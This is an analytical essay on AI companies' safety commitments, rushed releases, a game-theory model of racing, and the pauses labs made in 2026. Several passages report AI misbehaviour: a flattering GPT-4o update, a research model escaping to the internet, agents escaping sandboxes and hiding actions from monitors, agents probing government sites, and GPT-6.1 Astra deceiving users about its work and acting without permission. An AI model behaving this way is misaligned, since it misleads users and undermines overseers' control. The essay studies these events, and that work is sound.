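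Anthropic can reply that publishing a document is much easier than stopping a training run, so success with the first is little evidence of success with the second. It can also point out that it still promises to delay if its competitors are careful. This reply is reasonable, but it would be stronger if companies could verify each other's safeguards, because a promise to follow careful rivals has no effect while Anthropic can't tell whether they are careful.

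The premise about total risk is the weakest as Kaplan's critics would read it, because fewer companies training dangerous models should mean less danger. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The total risk is

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

If one of them stops and nothing else changes, it falls to

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9%

These figures are invented, but they show that a lone pause can remove about a quarter of the risk.

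Anthropic answers that if it stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the example, the pause would increase the total risk only if it raised each remaining company's risk from 2% to more than about 2.7%, which is a large effect for one company's absence. But if Anthropic is much safer than the others, with a risk of only 0.5%, their risk would have to rise only to about 2.2%. Whether this premise holds therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and how much its presence restrains them. Anthropic has published no estimate of either, and every company has an incentive to judge itself favorably.

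There is better evidence for the claim about doing good at the frontier. Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says some other companies then introduced similar ones. A company whose models are two years old would find it harder to study the newest dangers and would probably have less influence on its competitors and on governments.

But Anthropic also says it developed those classifiers to comply with its own policy, so some of the good it did at the frontier came from the kind of binding rule it has now removed. And a pause doesn't have to mean leaving the frontier permanently. Under the 2023 policy, customers would have kept their existing models while the company caught up on safeguards.

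Anthropic replies that the new roadmap will put similar pressure on its staff. By April 2026 it had met two of the roadmap's goals: it had started some ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Both achievements are modest, and neither required the company to give up a launch.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify everything Anthropic did. They are a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause whatever rivals do, but not to drop a promise of short delays, which hardly affect a company's position. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, so it could have kept a duty to pause for up to, say, three months and made longer pauses depend on rivals.

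### OpenAI's clause, and similar ones

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety commitments that depends on what rivals do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability to have adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

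When it announced this version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions. It would first:

1. rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed,
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
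4. keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. Its clear advantage over rewriting the promise later is that everyone knew about the exception in advance. If OpenAI met all four conditions, it would be keeping its promise. The clause also requires a rival to have released something, while Anthropic's 2025 footnote applied when a rival was on track to cross a threshold.

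The third condition gets easier to meet as a rival's behaviour gets worse, because once the rival has released a system that helps people make weapons, a second such system adds less risk. The fourth sets a minimum, but the least careful company determines it. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 9 out of 10 and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

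Google DeepMind included a broader version of the exception in its February 2025 framework. It recommended its safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Meta's model might not meet such a threshold if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, so a separate exception for rivals was unnecessary.

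In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had just determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the timing test, this rewrite deserves close attention. OpenAI would be keeping its promise if it specified the safeguards that the 2025 text called for at the Critical level, but if it removed or softened the duty to halt, it would be changing a rule just as a model may have triggered it.

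### A game with two companies

A simple game can test the reasoning these companies share. Two companies each have a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait for better safeguards or ship early. In each cell below, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher payoffs are better.

| | Rival waits | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
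| Company waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company ships early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by shipping early instead of 3 by waiting, and if the rival ships early, it gets 2 instead of 1. So the company does better by shipping early whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both ship early and get 2, though both would have gotten 3 by waiting.

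In this version, a promise to wait if the rival waits is worthless unless something enforces it, because a company does better by shipping even when it is certain its rival will wait.

Now suppose that a company that ships early alone faces lawsuits and loses customers who prefer the safer product, so that it gets 2.5 and not 4. Let q be the probability that the rival waits. The expected payoff from waiting is

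3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

and the expected payoff from shipping early is

2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Waiting is now at least as good as shipping early when 1 + 2q ≥ 2 + 0.5q, or q ≥ 2/3, so a company should wait if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to wait. It is stable for both companies to wait and also for both to ship early. Which outcome happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

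More generally, if the lone early shipper gets T, waiting pays when

q ≥ 1 / (4 − T)

If T is 2, a 50% chance that the rival will wait is enough, but if T is 3, the company would have to be certain that the rival will wait.

Kaplan's argument makes sense in both versions but leads to different conclusions. In the first, a lone promise to wait is a sacrifice, and only outside enforcement can change the result. In the second, companies can reach the better outcome if they have good reason to trust each other, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is the right kind of promise. Its demand for strong evidence about all of them is understandable. One rival shipping early may be enough to spoil the benefit of waiting, and if four rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to wait, the chance that all four wait is only about two-thirds.

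Real companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose the original payoffs apply and each company waits until the other ships early, then ships early in every later round. The first company to ship early gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If d is the probability that another round follows each one, the expected number of later rounds is d / (1 − d), so waiting is at least as good as shipping early when d is at least 1/2.

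OpenAI's clause looks a little like this strategy. In it, OpenAI warns rivals that it may respond in kind, which could discourage them from moving first. But the warning works only if companies can see each other's safeguards, and it fails if one of them thinks the next model will decide the race. The kind of model that Anthropic calls "highly capable" might make a company think so.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes differences in ability and degrees of caution, which the game leaves out. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that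 knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to be less careful. Anthropic's conditions require it to judge both how capable and how careful its competitors are, but in this model only knowing how careful they are clearly helps.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) focuses on five factors that would make companies cooperate, each corresponding to a number in the game: more trust that the other company will wait (q), a larger shared benefit if both wait (the 3), a smaller loss for a company that waits alone (the 1), a smaller gain for one that ships alone (the 4), and a larger shared harm if both ship early (the 2).

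Raising the payoff for a company that waits while its rival ships can therefore change the outcome too, as cutting the gain from shipping early does. In the version with lawsuits and lost customers, raising that payoff from 1 to 1.5 reduces the trust a company needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-half. Customers could raise it by staying with a company that delays a model for safety. A company could also raise its own payoff, as Anthropic's 2023 plan to finance a pause would have done.

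A public promise also reduces what a company gains from being the only one to ship early, because breaking the promise loses it trust. Anthropic's 2023 policy exposed the company to that loss. Version 3.0 removes most of the exposure in a close race with a careless rival, because Anthropic can now proceed in that case without breaking its word.

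## Hurried releases and the defence of learning by release

In the two-company game, each company simply chooses whether to ship early. Outsiders judging a real launch see only its date, so they can't tell whether a quick release came from haste, good planning or faster tools. A release is hurried if the company set the date before finishing the safety work, or moved it earlier because of a rival. Most launches need a planned date so that the company can arrange servers, staff and publicity, so setting the date before the safety work is done is only a warning sign. It becomes serious when bad test results could no longer change the date or the product.

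Internal dates are the best evidence that a release was hurried, because they show whether the company chose the launch day before it had the test results. Testers can say what they had to leave out, though they nearly always want more time. Problems found soon after launch are weaker evidence, because careful testing still misses some faults and a hurried release can turn out fine by luck.

### One week for GPT-4o

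The Washington Post reported in 2024, in an article reprinted in the Sun Journal, that invitations to the GPT-4o launch party went out before testing began. OpenAI's leaders had evidently settled on the May date by then. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests. This was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and employees complained about fitting the work into one week.

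A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. In April he and the company's leaders had discussed the tight schedule and agreed that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the group that advises leaders on the results to expect little time to study them. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

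The fallback is the best part of OpenAI's defence, because it meant that a bad test result could change what the company launched, though not the launch date. But it helped only with dangers that a week of testing could reveal and the advisers could recognise in the time left. The release was hurried, although the employees who complained also expected the model to pass.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, but did not say how much.

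### Days for o3

Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk further. OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests before its release in 2023. Some testers of o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI launched in April 2025, had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one of them said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

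Comparing six months with a few days may exaggerate the change. The six months appear to cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the few days are how long individual testers had with o3. OpenAI's own staff may have tested o3 for longer. GPT-4 also came before the Preparedness Framework, so part of the six months may have gone into developing tests that later teams could reuse.

Skipping a safety test is harder to excuse than shortening one. OpenAI had committed to testing models after fine-tuning them (giving them extra training on a narrow subject such as virology) to find out how much help a determined person could get from them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released before o3, said GPT-4o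 could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models.

Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no industry standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. But if OpenAI promised to run these tests, the lack of a standard doesn't release it from that promise.

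### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

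Before the launch, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

1. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good in general, but none of the launch tests measured flattery.
2. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and seemed to like it.
3. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly name flattery.

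OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would have made the company surer that people liked the update without showing whether it was good for them. If 60% of people preferred the flattering version, a test on 1,000 users would measure that share to within about 3 percentage points, and a test on a million to within about 0.1.

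OpenAI also had relevant knowledge that it didn't use. It had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch checks. According to the Wall Street Journal, some staff had warned that overusing users' ratings could make the model unsafe. Low (2025) reposts the account in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

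OpenAI repaired the model quickly. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed its system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This release was misjudged but not clearly hurried. OpenAI had finished its usual checks, and its review mentions neither a deadline nor a rival. The company promised to block future launches if testers' impressions suggest bad behaviour, even when the user metrics look good. The promise is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps it unless the company discloses what its testers thought.

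### "Code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

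A press report excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was the reason for the release date. She said the company had worked on the model for many months, and Fortune (2025) reports that selected business customers had been testing it for several weeks.

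Her account shows that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in a panic, but the company could still have brought the launch forward after finishing the model. The Journal also reported that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model, though those employees may have been concerned about quality rather than safety.

The best-known fault found after GPT-5.2's launch was the quality of its writing, which Altman admitted OpenAI had "screwed up". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off for technical gains, so it is not evidence that OpenAI ran out of time.

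Little is known about the code red's effect on safety work. The press named no safety projects among those delayed, and postponing autonomous agents may have reduced some risks. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2 described better responses to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025). OpenAI measured this itself, but the improvement is some evidence that the company did not neglect safety in the rush.

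A more worrying instruction in Altman's memo was to make "better use of user signals" so that OpenAI would top rankings such as LM Arena. User ratings had helped produce the flattering update seven months earlier. According to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these ratings and could now benefit from the rest. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing.

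The "code red" was also less unusual than it sounds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before to focus staff on a single goal. In spring 2025 it used a milder "code orange" to put more resources into the flattery problem, so the same method can also speed up safety work.

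### Faster tools, small updates and near-final versions

OpenAI says that automation lets it test models faster. If that fully explained the shorter times, the company would run the same tests as before and only the waiting would disappear. Some of the drop surely does come from automation. But let h be the share of GPT-4's six months, or roughly 180 days, that needed human judgement, and suppose that software now does everything else instantly. Testing would still take

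180 × h days

OpenAI could finish in seven days only if h were below about 4% or it hired many more people to work in parallel. Automation also doesn't explain why a newer model would go without the fine-tuning tests that an older one got, or why people involved in the process complained of insufficient resources.

Another defence is that small updates need less testing. This is reasonable for a corrected typo in a model's instructions. If it held generally, quick checks would mostly follow minor changes, and minor changes would rarely cause serious trouble. The defence fits how OpenAI handled the GPT-4o update, which the company expected to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce in advance. The effects were larger than expected, and OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

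o3 was a new model and one of OpenAI's most capable, so its short tests can't be explained as those of a small update. Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of an update. GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of the tasks in one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

Testers can also start before a model is finished by using a checkpoint, a version saved earlier in training. If the checkpoint is close enough to the final model, a short test at the end may be sufficient. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the models it releases, while a former technical employee called the practice bad, according to The Decoder.

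Whether testing a near-final version is enough probably depends on what the test measures. A model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to change much in the last stage of training, so a near-final version should do for many dangerous-capability tests. But the way a model treats users can change a lot, as it did with the flattering update. OpenAI started from a model it had already tested and released, and a few late adjustments altered the model's behaviour within one round of training. A company that tests near-final versions should therefore repeat its behaviour tests on the final one, which takes much less time than repeating every test.

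### The case for learning by release

OpenAI also has a more general defence of releasing models quickly. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, learns from how people use it, fixes the faults and applies the lessons to the next one. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use, but it later decided that this caution had been out of proportion to what the model could do. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI describes progress as a series of increasingly useful systems, with no single jump to a dangerous one. If that is right, today's system is the best place to learn how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

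The argument is good for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

With 10,000 test conversations the chance is about 10%, and with a million it is above 99.9%. Few laboratories could stage a million realistic conversations, but users of a popular chatbot will have that many quickly.

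However, the same arithmetic supports a small release. A million conversations would contain about 10 cases of the fault, while 100 million would contain about 1,000. Either number is enough to show that the fault exists, so the company can learn of it from a limited group of users and harm far fewer people, provided it is looking for the right thing. OpenAI's small test of the GPT-4o update failed because the company was mostly measuring whether people liked the answers.

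Waiting can also do harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. But he added that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). The need for defensive tools justifies releasing those tools soon, but not hurrying the release of every other model.

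### Robinson's objection

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that iterative deployment "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. The passage appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

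"Guarantees" is a strong word but not far wrong over many launches. If each launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46% over 12 launches and 92% over 50. Any method will fail sometimes, though, so the claim about scale matters more. Suppose that each round of repairs halves the chance of failure but that the next model could do three times as much damage:

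| Generation | Chance of failure | Damage if it fails | Expected damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 9 | 0.23 |

In this invented example, the company learns from every failure, but the expected damage still rises by half each time. Iterative deployment makes the world safer only if repairs reduce the chance of failure faster than new abilities increase the damage a failure would do. It also stops working if a failure is too large to recover from, because nobody can then apply the lesson.

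Robinson wants frontier companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. According to extracts published by Zvi, he never knowingly met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Aviation learned a great deal from crashes, which a defender of OpenAI could cite in reply, but airlines don't normally put passengers on an aircraft with a suspected fault to find out how serious the fault is.

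Those industries also understand their machines much better than anyone understands a large AI model. Robinson accepts this. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is a scientific problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. So he also wants new science before companies build significantly more capable systems. That would be a much greater burden on companies than hiring some aviation engineers, because they might have to stop building such systems for as long as the science takes.

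The Hugging Face break-in, which Robinson cites, only partly supports his argument. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so releasing models to customers more slowly would not have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI restarted its tests too soon, which supports his broader complaint about trial and error.

### What only use can teach

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, says he regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. In posts that Zvi quotes, he objects to releasing products with "already-known" flaws when this speeds up shipping but not learning. He adds that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

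This distinction is more useful than a general argument for or against early release. For each fault, we can ask what the company knew before launch and whether it needed the public to find out the rest. The flattering update falls between the two categories. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the fault, but its staff had discussed the risk and its testers had noticed something wrong. Users showed OpenAI how bad the problem was, but the company could have discovered it without them by testing for flattery in the laboratory. It decided to run such tests only after withdrawing the update.

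An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" told Brundage not to regret the idea of iterative deployment, which he called "a massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment. He is partly right, because years of public use have given outsiders evidence they could never have got from a secret project. But under his argument, every failure counts as a success as long as somebody learns from it. The argument also leaves open whether OpenAI could have learned the same lessons with less harm.

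Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, largely agreed with Robinson. He called the criticism about missing safety engineering "substantial and correct", and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Brundage and roon also disagreed less than it first seemed. Brundage replied that he had no regrets if the term only meant getting some real-world experience, but that he regretted its use to excuse sloppiness.

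OpenAI officially replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. OpenAI did hold back models in 2026, which supports its reply. But a company that pauses after something goes wrong is still using trial and error, unless it decided beforehand what would make it stop.

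### Rivals, or only speed

A hurried release doesn't by itself show competitive pressure. The company may want revenue sooner, or its leaders may be impatient or too confident.

| Release | Evidence of hurry | Evidence that rivals caused it | Evidence that safety work suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Strong: leaders set the date before the tests | None in the Post's report | Tests squeezed into a week; OpenAI says that was enough |
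| o3, April 2025 | Fairly strong: several testers' accounts | Unnamed sources mention Google, Meta and xAI | Reported lack of fine-tuning tests; OpenAI says it follows best practice |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weak: no known deadline | Indirect: reliance on users' approval | Admitted: OpenAI set aside testers' doubts |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Disputed: sources say the date moved forward | Strong for the code red, disputed for the date | None reported |

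The evidence that competition hurried a release is strongest for GPT-5.2, but nobody has shown that safety work suffered in that case. For the two GPT-4o releases, there is much better evidence of weak safety work but little evidence that rivals influenced the timing. Only the account of o3 links competition, haste and weaker safety work, and it relies on unnamed people who may not have known why their managers chose the release date. These cases are therefore better evidence that companies hurried releases than that competition made them do so.

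The wider trend is consistent with competitive pressure shortening tests. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, when it had a comfortable lead, and much less time testing later models as its competitors caught up. But its testing tools improved over the same period, and it began releasing models more often, so the trend alone is not enough to tell how much of the change was due to competition.

The flattering update shows why the two are easy to confuse. Even a company with no competitors would want its users to be happy, but rivals make this more urgent because unhappy users can switch to them. According to the Journal, OpenAI's staff tracked both GPT-4o's effect on daily users and its position against competitors' models on LM Arena.

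Robinson mostly blames culture. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he describes "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. Zvi finds serious faults at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he also sees deeper cultural problems at OpenAI, even though the two compete for many of the same customers. If Robinson is right, OpenAI might well keep hurrying even if its rivals slowed down.

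## Delays and pauses: when companies held models back

When Robinson resigned, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each did both. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always overrides caution. OpenAI had earlier spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no close rival then and risked little by waiting. By 2026 the leading companies were only months apart, so a company that waited risked falling behind.

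### Four acts that headlines call a pause

Press reports often use "pause" or "delay" for four different acts:

1. Restricting a model: the company lets some people use it and refuses others.
2. Delaying a release: the model will go on sale, but later than planned.
3. Cancelling a release: that version never goes on sale, though the company may reuse parts of it.
4. Pausing training: the company stops making a model more capable, or puts off starting.

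On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced several delays and pauses at once, and some reporters mixed them up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model, which would give its researchers six more weeks. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause on releases is separate and will last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers.

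A company that delays releasing a finished model loses sales, but its engineers can usually still use the model to help build the next one. If it pauses training instead, it loses technical ground, though its customers may not notice for months.

| Date in 2026 | Company and act | Trigger | Length | Released meanwhile or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic restricted its Mythos-class models | Safeguards against hacking not ready | About four months | Claude Opus 4.7, in use by May |
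| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| Summer | Anthropic paused some training and outside hacking tests | Its models had hacked three organisations | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| September | OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | "Critical" rating for cybersecurity | Open-ended | Astra itself, with the limits |
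| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in tests | Permanent for that version | GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below its standard | Until they improve | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |
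| November to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | None, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | As above |

The table leaves out two actions that had no clear start and end. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had withdrawn an internal model. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

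Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, according to a post by Amodei cited in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, under the name Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

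Amodei's post replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and listed nine decisions that Amodei said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. He had every reason to choose flattering examples, but one of them does show competitive pressure. Amodei said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

The restriction probably gave defenders useful time. In October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. So at most about eight months passed before a Chinese developer had nearly the same ability, and for about half of that time Anthropic limited access mostly to people fixing the flaws. However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day the company announced it.

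It is hard to tell how much Anthropic sacrificed. The company passed OpenAI in revenue this year, so it kept its place in the market despite four months of restricted access. It might have grown faster without the restriction, but the model's reputation for being too dangerous to sell may have been good publicity.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company also held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both steps followed the Hugging Face break-in. Neither visibly delayed OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which the company began rolling out six days after restarting the large run.

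OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and, according to Axios, reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI gave up much less business than Anthropic did with its restriction, because ordinary customers could still buy Astra and use it for everything else.

The September pause, which was broader, came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of its agents' behaviour on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

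The dates suggest that the government sites did not trigger the pause. OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, five days before the disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the more likely cause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This was the escape that OpenAI's monitors caught within 15 minutes.

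OpenAI says that during the 11-day pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws before ending the pause, and said that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

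Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from their own review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

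### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the training pause, although it told the Wall Street Journal that the pause didn't cover this model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper two reasons for abandoning the release, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also overstepped its instructions, going ahead without permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

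Altman made the decision sound more routine. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, he said on CNBC that it was in the "normal course" of business and that OpenAI wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users.

Both accounts can be true, since an agent that lies about its work is both unsafe and a bad product. If Jain's concerns were decisive, OpenAI's safety tests stopped a launch that the business wanted. If Altman's were, even a company with no interest in safety might have done the same, and the case is weak evidence about whether safety concerns can outweigh competitive pressure.

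GPT-6.1 Astra would have annoyed customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. The company also had little to lose, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and it hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. A fairer test of whether a company will hold a model back for safety is a fault that customers like. OpenAI faced one in April 2025, when users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it released that version despite its testers' doubts.

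By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company admitted tends to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That tendency sounds related to the dishonesty Jain described. Without scores for all three versions on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mostly fixed the fault or decided to accept it.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic had already slowed some work in the summer. On 30 July, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. On 31 August, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

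The November announcement was different because Anthropic said no incident had prompted it. In a 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that gap.

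Six weeks also brings more progress than it used to. METR studied Anthropic from the inside this autumn and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. At that rate, six weeks of progress now equals about 12 weeks of progress in 2025, or about 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times.

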